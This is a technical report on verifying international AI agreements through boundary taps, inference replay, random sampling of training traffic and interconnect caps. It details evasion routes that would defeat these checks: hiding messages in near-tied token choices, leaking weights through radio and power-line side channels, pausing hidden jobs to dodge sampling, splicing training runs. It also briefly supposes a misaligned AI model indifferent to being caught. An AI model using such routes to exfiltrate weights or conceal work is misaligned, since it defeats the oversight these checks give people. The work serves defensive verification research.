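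Amodo Design has since tested the hashing step, as reported in its *Network Traffic Hashing*, on a 32-core server receiving data over a 400-gigabit link. Two of the three families of hash function kept up with 1,500-byte packets, but none kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less, and a packet carrying one token is only about 200 bytes. An operator could deal with this at the boundary by dividing the traffic among several servers or putting more tokens in each packet. Amodo Design expects schemes that tap 10,000 links or more to need FPGAs or custom chips, which it has not yet tested.

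Another difficulty is that the two faster families require a secret key. If only the verifier has the key, the prover can't recompute the hashes to check them for a hidden message. If the prover has it too, the functions no longer reliably prevent forgery. The third family, BLAKE3, works without a key but reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. Cankaya and colleagues would use SHA-3, another keyless function, and calculate that a $4,000 FPGA could run it at 400 gigabits a second with about 13 per cent of its circuits.

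Amodo Design considers what to hash to be the most important open question. A later recomputation has to reproduce the data exactly, including where the system split it into packets, or an honest prover will fail the challenge.

### What a complete record proves

Even a perfect record of the boundary shows only what left the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device blocks the removal of results but does not directly prevent secret work. The device also can't settle the small choices in the model's answers that recomputation leaves open, which they consider by far the largest remaining channel.

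They also suggest that repeated successful challenges would give the verifier confidence that the cluster had no time for hidden work. This holds only if the declared work takes up nearly all of the cluster's capacity. Suppose 100,000 H100 processors spend 80 per cent of their time on declared requests. Their remaining time is equivalent to 20,000 processors working full-time, which could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the training speed assumed earlier for the 256-processor unit. That is 14 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and every challenge would still succeed. The wider system in Cankaya's working paper therefore also accounts for how the processors spend their time and periodically wipes their memory.

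### Other ways out of the building

The record is also complete only if data has no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring ensures this. Harack and colleagues explain that ensuring it is difficult because the prover would have to show that no hardware in the building can send a signal outside, and that nobody could bring in such hardware unnoticed. Both tasks get harder as transmitters shrink.

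*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in May 2026, proposes limiting leaks to a few kilobits a second instead of trying to stop them all. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years.

Without defences, the leaks could be much faster. In one experiment, radio emission from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, compared with about 1,000 in the three-metre laboratory test mentioned earlier. Hidden devices could send megabits a second along power cables. The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the limit for any such channel:

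> capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures around groups of racks and raise the noise with jammers. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, a difference of 62 decibels. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but enclosures for AI racks need openings for air, water and cables. The verifier can also subtract its own jamming from what its sensors pick up to detect a transmitter hidden in the noise.

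Power cables are harder to secure because a filter must let through the supply current and other low frequencies. MIRI calculates that these frequencies could carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits a second per cable, or 0.6 to 4.3 megabits a second for the 64 cables of an eight-rack unit. It expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable.

The remaining leaks add up across a large site. A cluster of 100,000 processors would contain about 174 of these units. If each leaked 5 kilobits a second and all the signals got out of the building, together they could leak a one-terabyte model in three and a half months. The limit would therefore have to apply to the whole building, which makes the outer walls as important as the enclosures. It would still do little to protect something as short as an encryption key or a one-line result.

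MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. That is at least ten times the relative cost of the boundary taps, and it excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden hardware could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each time. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and the design still needs a prototype that experts can try to defeat. MIRI is also unsure whether inspectors would find a transmitter that a state had built into an ordinary-looking component. It argues that inspectors nevertheless have an advantage, because a prover who wants to stay in the agreement has to evade every inspection.

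## Recomputing outputs from inputs: how much outgoing traffic stays unexplained

Once a gateway has overwritten the packet headers and hashed the rest, a dishonest prover can hide a message mainly in the wording of the answers. It could alter a few words before the text reaches the gateway, and the hash would match the altered text. The verifier can detect the change only by running the model again, and how much the prover can still hide depends on how closely the second run has to match the first.

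### Replaying a recorded answer

At each position in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a separate sampling step picks one. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each score and taking the token with the highest total:

> chosen token = the token with the largest value of (score + temperature × noise)

The temperature sets how much randomness affects the choice of each token. The randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. A verifier with the prompt, the model and the seed can work out which token the model should have generated.

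The verifier can feed the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together, as if both were a prompt, and get the scores for every position in one pass instead of generating the answer again token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as fast as generating text. It also keeps one disagreement from affecting the rest of the check. If the second run picks "beside" where the original had "on", the one-pass check still scores the next position as following "on", whereas a freely generated answer would continue from "beside" and become a different sentence.

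If arithmetic were exact, the inputs would fully determine the outputs. But processors round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model adds up thousands of products for each score, in an order that depends on the type of processor, the software and the number of requests the model is handling at once.

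The resulting differences are tiny and change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose "big" has a total of 7.3021 and "large" has 7.3019. A rounding difference of 0.0003 in the replay can reverse their order, and an honest operator's answer then contains a word that the verifier would not have chosen. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

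### How far honest runs disagree

A verifier who accepted no mismatches would accuse honest operators, so DiFR measures how far the recorded token's total falls below that of the verifier's own choice. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.0002, but not a gap of 3. In the team's tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

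Averaging the gaps over many tokens can also reveal that a prover is running something other than the declared model. For example, a prover could secretly quantise the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and use the saved computing time for undeclared work. DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit version from the declared one almost perfectly after 300 tokens. The test was weaker when the verifier had to accept either of two processor types as valid. For one model, a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 then became hard to distinguish from normal variation.

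Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which detected quantisation after only two tokens. These fingerprints can't limit hidden messages because they show only that the internal activity fits the text. A prover could write any text, run it through the model and produce a matching fingerprint, so checking how the text was sampled still requires the seed.

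In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use the token check to limit how much can leak. They assume that the attacker controls the serving machines and has an outside accomplice who can send any prompt. They also assume that the attacker cannot reach the checking server, the log or the random choice of answers to check. They replayed answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using four open models.

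Counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position limits how much a hidden message could carry, without guessing how an attacker would encode it. If the check would accept *n* tokens, the choice among them carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The choice carries nothing if only one token is acceptable, up to one bit if two are, and up to about 17 bits if the whole 151,936-token vocabulary of Qwen3-30B-A3B is. The check labels a failed token "suspicious" if it was among the model's own top choices and "dangerous" if it was further down the list.

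The 0.5 per cent leak limit mentioned earlier comes from this count for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper is inconsistent about the accompanying false-alarm rate, which is below one in 100 in the abstract and one in 10,000 in the introduction.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested the rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and found that false alarms were a serious problem. Honest replays of four models disagreed on 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens, and 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one disagreement. When the team raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, nearly every honest series of 250 answers triggered it. This is a harsh reading of the rule, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, but a verifier needs some method for doing so.

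Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1 and triggers an alarm when it reaches 200. An answer raises the score if it contains a mismatch wide enough to be rare in honest traffic, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If honest traffic continues to resemble the sample used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

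This method caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, at leak rates of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. Attackers who knew the seed could make their changes look more like rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 0.5 per cent figure, a leak of 0.03 bits per token did not set off the alarm within 250 answers. A longer series might have set it off, and a large cluster produces far more than 250 answers a second.

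### From bits per token to megabits per second

Cankaya and colleagues use the 0.5 per cent figure to estimate the leak from a whole data centre:

> 0.005 × 17 bits ≈ 0.1 bits per token
>
> 200,000 processors × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits per second
>
> 1 terabyte ÷ 40 megabits per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of more than 200 days uses the same half a per cent but assumes only about a terabyte of traffic a day. The traffic here is about 73 terabytes a day (400 million tokens a second at 17 bits each).

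Cankaya and colleagues describe 40 megabits a second as a worst case, in which every processor is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer. They assume 2,000 tokens a second per processor, close to the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for its decoding servers, so the estimate leaves out the servers that process prompts. Including those servers in DeepSeek's proportions lowers the average to about 1,500 tokens a second and the leak to 30 megabits a second. Quiet hours would reduce the leak further. The assumption that the attacker controls every answer is more plausible, because the prover runs the service and can read all the answers after they leave the cluster.

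The 0.5 per cent estimate may be too low because it comes from ordinary chatbot prompts. Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker could search for prompts that produce more near-ties, but they leave open how much this would help.

A research note by Cankaya gives a far lower figure, about 100 bits a second, for a boundary with strict rules on everything that leaves, including status reports and message order. The estimate is for 100,000 processors handling 10,000 requests a second, and Cankaya calls the note's numbers "informed guesses at best".

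The size of the cluster explains little of the gap. The smaller cluster generates 100 million tokens a second, so 0.1 free bits per token would add up to 10 megabits a second. A limit of 100 bits a second leaves the answers at most a millionth of a bit per token. The low figure therefore makes sense only if the verifier can reproduce the answers exactly, and the note does treat them as derivable from the inputs. The rest of the outgoing traffic has to be almost fixed too. At 10,000 requests a second, the limit allows a hundredth of a bit per request, so one free bit in each answer's identifier would exceed it a hundredfold.

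| Kind of replay | Free bits per token | Possible leak per second | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 6.8 gigabits | 20 minutes |
| Tolerant, upper limit | 0.1 | 40 megabits | 2.3 days |
| Tolerant, attack that escaped detection | 0.03 | 12 megabits | 8 days |
| Exact, with strict rules for all other traffic | 0.000001 or less | 100 bits | 2,500 years |

The last row is for the cluster of 100,000 processors, and the others are for 200,000.

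The research note's threshold of concern for the smaller cluster is 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second, the rate needed to smuggle out 0.1 per cent of the cluster's output. With tolerant replay, the cluster could leak three to six times as much. To get the leak below 1.6 megabits a second, the verifier would have to reduce the residual to 0.016 bits per token, about half the rate of the attack that escaped detection.

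Cankaya calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and it is rather generous to the prover. At 400 tokens per answer, 0.1 per cent of the output would be more than 20 million secret answers a day, and compression would let the prover fit more text into the same number of bits. To limit the loss to 0.01 per cent, the verifier would have to lower the threshold to between 160 and 320 kilobits a second.

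### When a few bits are enough

Even 100 bits a second is about a megabyte a day, as much text as a long novel. That is far too slow to steal a large model but more than enough to send the one-line result of a secret experiment. For example, identifying the best of 16 training recipes would take four bits.

Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every bit is probably futile, so they would rely on separate checks of how the processors spend their time. An experiment that occupies thousands of processors for weeks should be easier to detect than a four-bit message about it.

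### Why the same method fails for incoming traffic

The verifier can recompute an answer because the prompt and model that determine it are on record. The prompt itself comes from a person or program outside the cluster, so the verifier has no way to calculate what it should have been.

Prompts can also hide a lot of data. At full load, the 256-processor unit described earlier takes in about 1.8 megabytes of prompts a second, so a data centre with 780 such units would take in 1.4 gigabytes a second. If senders could put any data they liked in those prompts, a terabyte of undeclared model weights could enter in about 12 minutes. Prompts that had to look like ordinary prose would carry much less, but images and video have more room. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a gateway could rewrite prompts and media while preserving their meaning. This might make the service worse, and they leave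 the idea for future research.

The verifier can't check incoming traffic this way, but it still needs a record of that traffic, because without one there would be nothing to replay.

### Making the replay exact

The verifier could stop tolerating mismatches if a replay reproduced the original arithmetic to the last bit. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether ordinary software already allows this. Cankaya ran two common serving programs, unmodified, on rented NVIDIA processors and compared the numbers the models produced in repeated runs.

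The numbers were identical whenever runs used the same processor type, software, number format for the weights, division of the model among processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Two processors of the same type rented from different companies also gave identical numbers. Changing the contents of the other requests in a batch had no effect as long as their number stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software let parallel threads add to a running total in whatever order they finished, so even identical runs gave different numbers. For one such model, switching to a different routine solved the problem.

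Most of these conditions are fixed before the service starts, so mainly the batch size at each step needs logging. The verifier also doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA processors on an ordinary CPU. In a test on a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in the attention block, the more complicated half of each layer. Replaying 3,200 long exchanges a day from a model with 100 billion active weights would take about three server CPUs without imitating the chip. Cankaya expects the imitation to multiply that load at least tenfold, which would still be small beside a cluster of 100,000 processors.

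These are controlled experiments, and a live service would be harder to replay. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. Most leading models are of this kind. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new type of arithmetic. Long sessions also complicate replay, because a coding agent's later requests reuse results cached from earlier ones. An exact replay of turn 200 may therefore need the batch sizes from the 199 turns before it.

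Exact replay also lets the prover choose which requests to process together, and the batch size can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. Either output would pass the check as long as the log was accurate. The verifier could remove this choice by requiring a declared rule for grouping requests, or software whose results don't depend on batch size.

DeepSeek built software of the second kind for its V4 models. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek's technical report of April 2026 describes deterministic routines that give the same result at any batch size, with minimal loss of speed overall and almost none when writing answers. An earlier set of routines from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20 per cent. Because DeepSeek's result comes from a system in production, it is strong evidence that exact replay is practical for a leading model.

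However, DeepSeek's routines remove a trace that can help the verifier detect hidden work. With ordinary software, an undeclared request in a batch changes the batch size and can alter the last digits of the declared results, which exposes the request. A verifier may therefore have to choose between closing a channel for hidden messages and keeping a way to detect hidden work. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require provers to use software that preserves the trace.

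Newer methods weaken the case for statistical checks, which Karvonen and colleagues expected to remain necessary because real operators mix processor types and software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the order of additions depend only on the size of the calculation. With this change, the model's linear layers, which multiply large tables of numbers, gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA processors. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens by a fast method that may vary, and releases them to the user only after the same model has checked them. Under an international agreement, the verifier could also require such software, which an ordinary customer can't do.

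If some near-ties remain, another option is to take the choice of token away from the prover. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, whenever several tokens are plausible. Cankaya and colleagues would have the cluster send the scores of about 50 candidates to the gateway, which would add enough noise to outweigh the rounding errors and then choose one token to return. They estimate that this would increase the time per token by less than 0.02 per cent.

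A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data, could eventually make replay unnecessary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes switching to such proofs if they become viable. In 2025 they were still far from practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The proofs also require deterministic arithmetic.

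### Replaying a training run

During inference, the weights stay the same between requests, so the verifier can check a single exchange without replaying the others. Training changes the weights at every step, so replaying step 50,000 exactly requires the weights from step 49,999, and one rounding difference affects everything that follows. Training software also has more sources of real randomness. Cankaya points out that some common routines for computing gradients add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and that combining gradients from many processors can introduce the same problem.

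Deterministic versions of these routines exist. Cankaya, citing DeepSeek's report, says that developers of leading models already prefer them because they make training more stable and reproducible. The evidence comes from one company, but these benefits give operators a reason to adopt deterministic training even without a treaty.

Checkpoints make the dependence on earlier steps easier to handle. If the prover saves one every 100 steps, the verifier can start from a random checkpoint, rerun the next 100 steps and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Cankaya's research note proposes a similar partial replay for data sampled from the training network. Such a replay would take much more computation than checking an answer. If 100 steps took 10,000 processors ten minutes, a checking facility with 100 processors would need about 17 hours. It would also have to add the numbers in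 the same order as the original cluster.

A training job has little need to send anything out while it is running. The prover could round the error rate in each progress report to three decimal places, which would remove most of the digits that a replay couldn't reproduce. The finished model is a bigger problem. Even if the verifier could reproduce all but the last bit of each weight in a trillion-weight model, those last bits could hide 125 gigabytes of data. This doesn't matter while the model stays inside the cluster, but before the prover deploys it elsewhere, the verifier would need either an exactly reproducible training run or a gateway that overwrites the uncertain bits.

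## Sampling the training fabric at random

Replaying a training run from its checkpoints can confirm that the declared run produces the declared weights, but not that the processors did nothing else. A verifier can look for undeclared work by recording some of the traffic between processors. Baker and colleagues propose a network-tap layer, in which devices vetted by both sides would log a random sample of the traffic between racks, servers or individual processors.

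Even one tap produces too much data to keep. On a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The log in the outline by Baker and colleagues also includes kernels, the small programs that the processors run. Computers that both sides trust would rerun some of these kernels to check that they do what the verifier thinks they do.

The verifier then has to show that the logged kernels and data come only from the declared code. It could work out from the declared code what the log should contain, or try to reconstruct the code from the log. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They suggest that the prover's software could make it easier by sending the taps specially formatted information during the job. Cankaya's design relies on such information.

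### Opening one link at a time

Cankaya puts a passive splitter on every link that leaves a 256-processor unit. The prover could send an undeclared job's traffic over any link left untapped. The diverted light from all 256 links goes to an optical switch. The verifier picks one link at a time at random, and the switch passes only that link's light to an FPGA, which timestamps and records what arrives. Since the splitters always divert the same share of light, the prover can't tell from the live network which link the verifier is recording.

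Cankaya suggests recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic. Counting both directions, the links can carry 204.8 terabits a second, so the sample would be about 20 gigabits a second. A single open link can carry 800 gigabits a second in the two directions together, 40 times as much. The FPGA would therefore record an open link for only about a fortieth of the time:

> 1/256 of the links × 1/40 of the time ≈ 0.01 per cent

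Even this small share adds up to about 216 terabytes a day, about 26 times the volume of all the answers the unit could send out. Cankaya names evidence storage as one of the main limits on the sampling rate. The verifier could discard most of the recordings immediately, since it will have time to audit only a few.

One 256-port switch is enough only if each link uses a single fibre in each direction and the verifier records one direction. With four-pair cables, the 2,048 strands would require eight switches. The switches would also have to open all of a link's strands together, because each strand carries only part of the data. Cankaya lists this among the problems that still need work, along with finding a sampling device that is easier to mass-produce.

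### Matching a sample to a declared computation

At the boundary, the tap sends out a hash and the prover keeps the data. This is harder inside the cluster, where the traffic is too large to store. The prover would have to regenerate it, and a gradient with one wrong bit would fail the hash check. Cankaya therefore proposes that the tap store the sampled numbers themselves, so that the checking system can tolerate small rounding differences. These samples would contain the prover's secrets, so they would have to stay in a sealed system on the site. Alternatively, the prover could regenerate every bit from a log of its software and batch sizes, but Cankaya considers this more speculative.

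A captured array of numbers identifies a computation very well. A gradient depends on every example in at least one batch of training data, and a slice of KV cache can serve as a fingerprint for tens of thousands of tokens. Two different jobs are very unlikely to produce the same array. But a declared job produces an enormous number of intermediate results, and the verifier has to know which one to compare with the sample. Cankaya would have the prover's software label each transfer with:

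- the job's identifier
- the type of array, such as a gradient, a KV cache or an activation (a layer's intermediate output)
- the layer of the model
- the token position
- the training step.

The labels are tiny compared with the arrays, and the verifier doesn't need to trust them. If the prover puts a declared job's label on an undeclared transfer, the replay will produce different numbers.

For example, a label might identify a sample as the gradient for layer 40 at step 50,060. The checking system loads the declared checkpoint from step 50,000, repeats the next 60 steps on the declared data and compares the resulting gradient for layer 40 with the sample. To check an activation from a model that is answering users, it takes the prompt from the front-end record, runs the model as far as the labelled layer and compares the activation at the labelled position with the sample.

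Gradients probably need one more label, to identify which processors contributed to a captured piece. When processors add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, a captured piece may contain contributions from three processors or from 300, and the checking system has to include the right ones. Cankaya's list has no entry for this.

The comparison also has to allow for differences between machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that two models trained on different types of processor can end up with different weights, even with the same data order and random seed. Starting from a recent checkpoint gives these differences only a few dozen steps to grow. Baker and colleagues cite some training experiments in which the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but they say such checks have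 had only limited experimental testing.

### How many samples to audit

If a share *q* of the transfers is undeclared and the verifier audits *n* random samples, the chance of sampling at least one undeclared transfer is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the same formula as for false records at the boundary.

Cankaya works out the consequences in an appendix to the working paper:

| Samples audited | Chance of a hit if 1% is undeclared | Chance of a hit if 0.1% is undeclared | Share ruled out with 95% confidence if there are no hits |
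|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | above 0.03% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of a hit takes about 3/*q* audits.

The formula assumes that the prover can't predict the samples. A prover that could find out which link the switch had opened could pause the undeclared job until the switch moved to another link. The formula also assumes that the samples are separate random draws. Ten thousand consecutive packets from one link probably all belong to the same job, so they count as roughly one sample.

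The figure of 3,000 audits also assumes that the replay always recognises an undeclared transfer. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about 6,000. Commenters on Cankaya's working paper doubted that exact replay could work across a whole fleet, because a single unpredictable component or a software update can break it. A comparison that tolerates some differences is less fragile, but it makes it easier for the prover to pass off one computation as another.

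Finally, sampling only covers transfers that cross a tapped link. Work that stays inside one unit or one copper rack never crosses one, so its *q* is zero and no number of audits will find it. A job that communicates rarely is also harder to find than its size suggests, because it might use 1 per cent of the processors but account for only 0.1 per cent of the transfers.

Replaying the samples may be harder than collecting them. In the earlier example, a checking facility with 100 processors needed about 17 hours to repeat 100 steps of a run on 10,000 processors. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a random sample falls on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the average audit takes a little over eight hours. The facility could complete about 290 audits in 100 days, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of finding an undeclared share of 1 per cent, but only a 25 per cent chance if the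 share is 0.1 per cent. To complete 3,000 audits in the same time, it would need about 1,000 processors, a tenth as many as the run uses. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the work but add storage traffic.

Random audits are unlikely to find a violation that occurs only once. Baker and colleagues describe a prover who joins segments of different training runs and declares them as one run. Each segment replays correctly, and only the joins are false. If one of 50,000 steps is false, 3,000 audits have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues instead recommend testing every segment with checks that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

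The more processors a set of samples covers, the more computing a given share represents. Cankaya cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI processors are equivalent to about 15 million H100s. If the verifier drew one set of 3,000 samples from all of them, an undeclared 0.1 per cent would equal 15,000 H100s, enough for a very large training run. The verifier would therefore want a separate set of samples for each large site.

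### What the taps would cost

Cankaya estimates that the sampling equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, including $10,000 to $15,000 for the optical switch and $5,000 for the FPGA. This is about 0.2 per cent of the price of a unit, which Cankaya puts at $12 million. Taps at lower levels of the optical network could cost up to 1.5 per cent of that price, mainly because many of those links would need new transceivers. If a unit needed eight switches instead of one, the switches alone would cost 0.7 to 1 per cent.

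Storage traffic is light enough for the verifier to hash all of it. A unit has 128 storage ports of 200 gigabits a second, or 25.6 terabits a second in total, but the traffic comes in bursts. Using figures from DeepSeek's file system, Cankaya assumes the ports run at about 6 per cent of capacity on average. Equipment that can hash 3 terabits a second, about twice the average traffic, could be enough if several units shared it and the prover did not saturate all the storage links at once.

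Cankaya puts the cost of these storage taps at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's cost in the main text of the research note, but at 0.6 to 0.75 per cent in the appendix. The appendix lists $15,000 to $30,000 for FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 for optical receivers, which together come to 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the price of a unit. Storage networks without a suitable fibre link would also need new transceivers, which would add about $40,000. With the cheaper receivers, the total would then be $75,000 to $90,000, which matches the higher range. The appendix presents the higher range as the cost before any new transceivers, but that range seems to include them already.

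The hashes would show which models and datasets the processors loaded and when they saved checkpoints. This could expose an undeclared model even if it ran entirely inside one rack, provided it arrived over the storage network. It would not expose extra, secret use of a declared model. The prover would have to keep the underlying data until the verifier had checked it. At the assumed average, a unit moves more than 16 petabytes a day, although much of that is probably repeated reads of the same files.

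The supply of optical switches could limit a worldwide agreement more than cost would. Cankaya cites market research that estimates production at about 10,000 switches in 2023 and forecasts more than 50,000 in 2029. At one switch per 256 processors, 15 million processors would need about 58,600 switches. Cankaya's total of 390,600 is for 100 million processors, the stock Epoch AI expects by 2027. More recent forecasts for the switch market are higher, and Cankaya thinks production is low mainly because demand has been low. The research note proposes installing boundary taps first, storage taps over the following months or year, and the sampling equipment over several years.

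### Deterrence and false alarms

Checking such a small part of the traffic makes sense only if the prover is afraid of being caught. Cankaya takes this argument from the computer scientists Aumann and Lindell, who studied adversaries willing to cheat only if they can stay hidden. Checks deter such an adversary when:

> chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, deterrence requires the loss from being caught to be more than four times what the cheater hopes to gain. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to escape every check, while one who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until something works. One reader of the working paper pointed out that the deterrence argument may not apply to a misaligned AI model acting on its own, which might not care what happens after it is caught.

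Other readers objected that detecting a mismatch deters cheating only if people believe the result. A mismatch can also come from a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If false alarms are common, inspectors will learn to dismiss mismatches, including those that cheating can cause. Cankaya recognises this problem but also warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation.

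The size of the problem depends on the false-alarm rate. If 1 per cent of honest samples fail the check, the verifier should expect about 30 false alarms in 3,000 audits, though chance could easily make it 20 or 40. If 0.1 per cent of the transfers were undeclared, they would add only three real hits, too few to notice in the total. An undeclared share of 1 per cent would double the number of alarms and stand out. To detect the smaller share from the total alone, the verifier would need around 90,000 audits. It would also have to know the false-alarm rate accurately, and a prover who expected to cheat later would have a reason to inflate that rate during testing.

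The objection is most persuasive for checks that require judgement. Cankaya's wider system includes AI inspectors that would read records and decide, for example, whether someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is much less ambiguous. So is checking stored data against a hash, because a prover that can't produce matching data has failed the challenge, and rounding can't explain the mismatch. A gradient mismatch is less clear, since the declaration may be false or the equipment may have failed.

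Cankaya replied to the critics that common software for running models already gives repeatable results, which removes one source of false alarms. The critic who had raised this point conceded it for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. The critic thought those audits were where the evidence would be most ambiguous.

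When a replay disagrees with the record, the two sides can find the step where the computations diverged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* describes an existing procedure that repeatedly halves the disputed stretch until only that step remains. This takes about seven comparisons for 100 steps, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or a lie.

Cankaya says that the two sides must agree in advance on a procedure for settling that question, but leaves its design open. Baker and colleagues partly describe such a procedure. The verifier would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent joint commission, and could then investigate the suspicious area more closely. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive inspections or, in extreme cases, for the cluster to shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings,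 so that a prover can't build up a serious violation from many small, deniable ones. These penalties would sometimes fall on an honest operator with faulty equipment.

With this sampling design, the verifier can fairly easily investigate suspect links more closely by opening them more often and auditing more of what it records. But a prover who receives a request for clarification can stop the undeclared job before the extra sampling begins. The verifier would therefore have reason to keep some unaudited samples from earlier weeks, despite the cost of storing them.

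## Capping traffic between groups of processors: the 2026 interconnect-limit experiment

Taps and replays both depend on the contents of the traffic. A verifier could instead limit how much data may pass between groups of processors and ignore what the data contains, so the prover could encrypt all of it. Groups that train one model together have to exchange gradients, which are enormous. Groups that answer users can work independently and need to send and receive little more than text. A low enough limit would therefore stop the groups from training together but let each of them keep answering users.

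### From the fixed set to a bandwidth limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) traces the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 described a "fixed set", a small number of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a fixed set with a looser arrangement, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. If developers learned to train with less communication, an adjustable cap would be easier to tighten than a fixed set.

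In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of 128 chips with fast internal links and an outside link that can carry a text service's tokens but not training gradients. They consider limiting the outside link in this way one of the more promising ways to tell what a cluster is doing. It needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the prover's code. They warn that advances in distributed training could let many sites, each with a few thousand chips, carry out one large run together. Scher later supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's project, so their experiment is not an independent test of the proposal.

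Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the gap between training and serving for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. Suppose each group sends and receives one set every ten seconds, while a group that serves the model has 72 processors, each handling 10,000 tokens a second:

> training: 2 × 1.34 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 270 gigabytes per second
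>
> serving: 72 × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second

Training needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth as serving. The serving figure is optimistic because it counts only compactly encoded tokens. At Cankaya's 250 bytes per token, most of which is formatting, serving would need 180 megabytes a second. To reach the lower figure, the operator would have to strip the formatting before the text crossed the capped connection and restore it on the other side.

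### Anthropic's limit on outgoing data

Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth for a different purpose, which is to protect its models' weights from theft. The weights are a very large file, so the limit makes stealing them slower and easier to notice. Greenblatt proposed such limits in 2024. Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025 according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is removing the weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish unnoticed, even after compromising much of the company's network.

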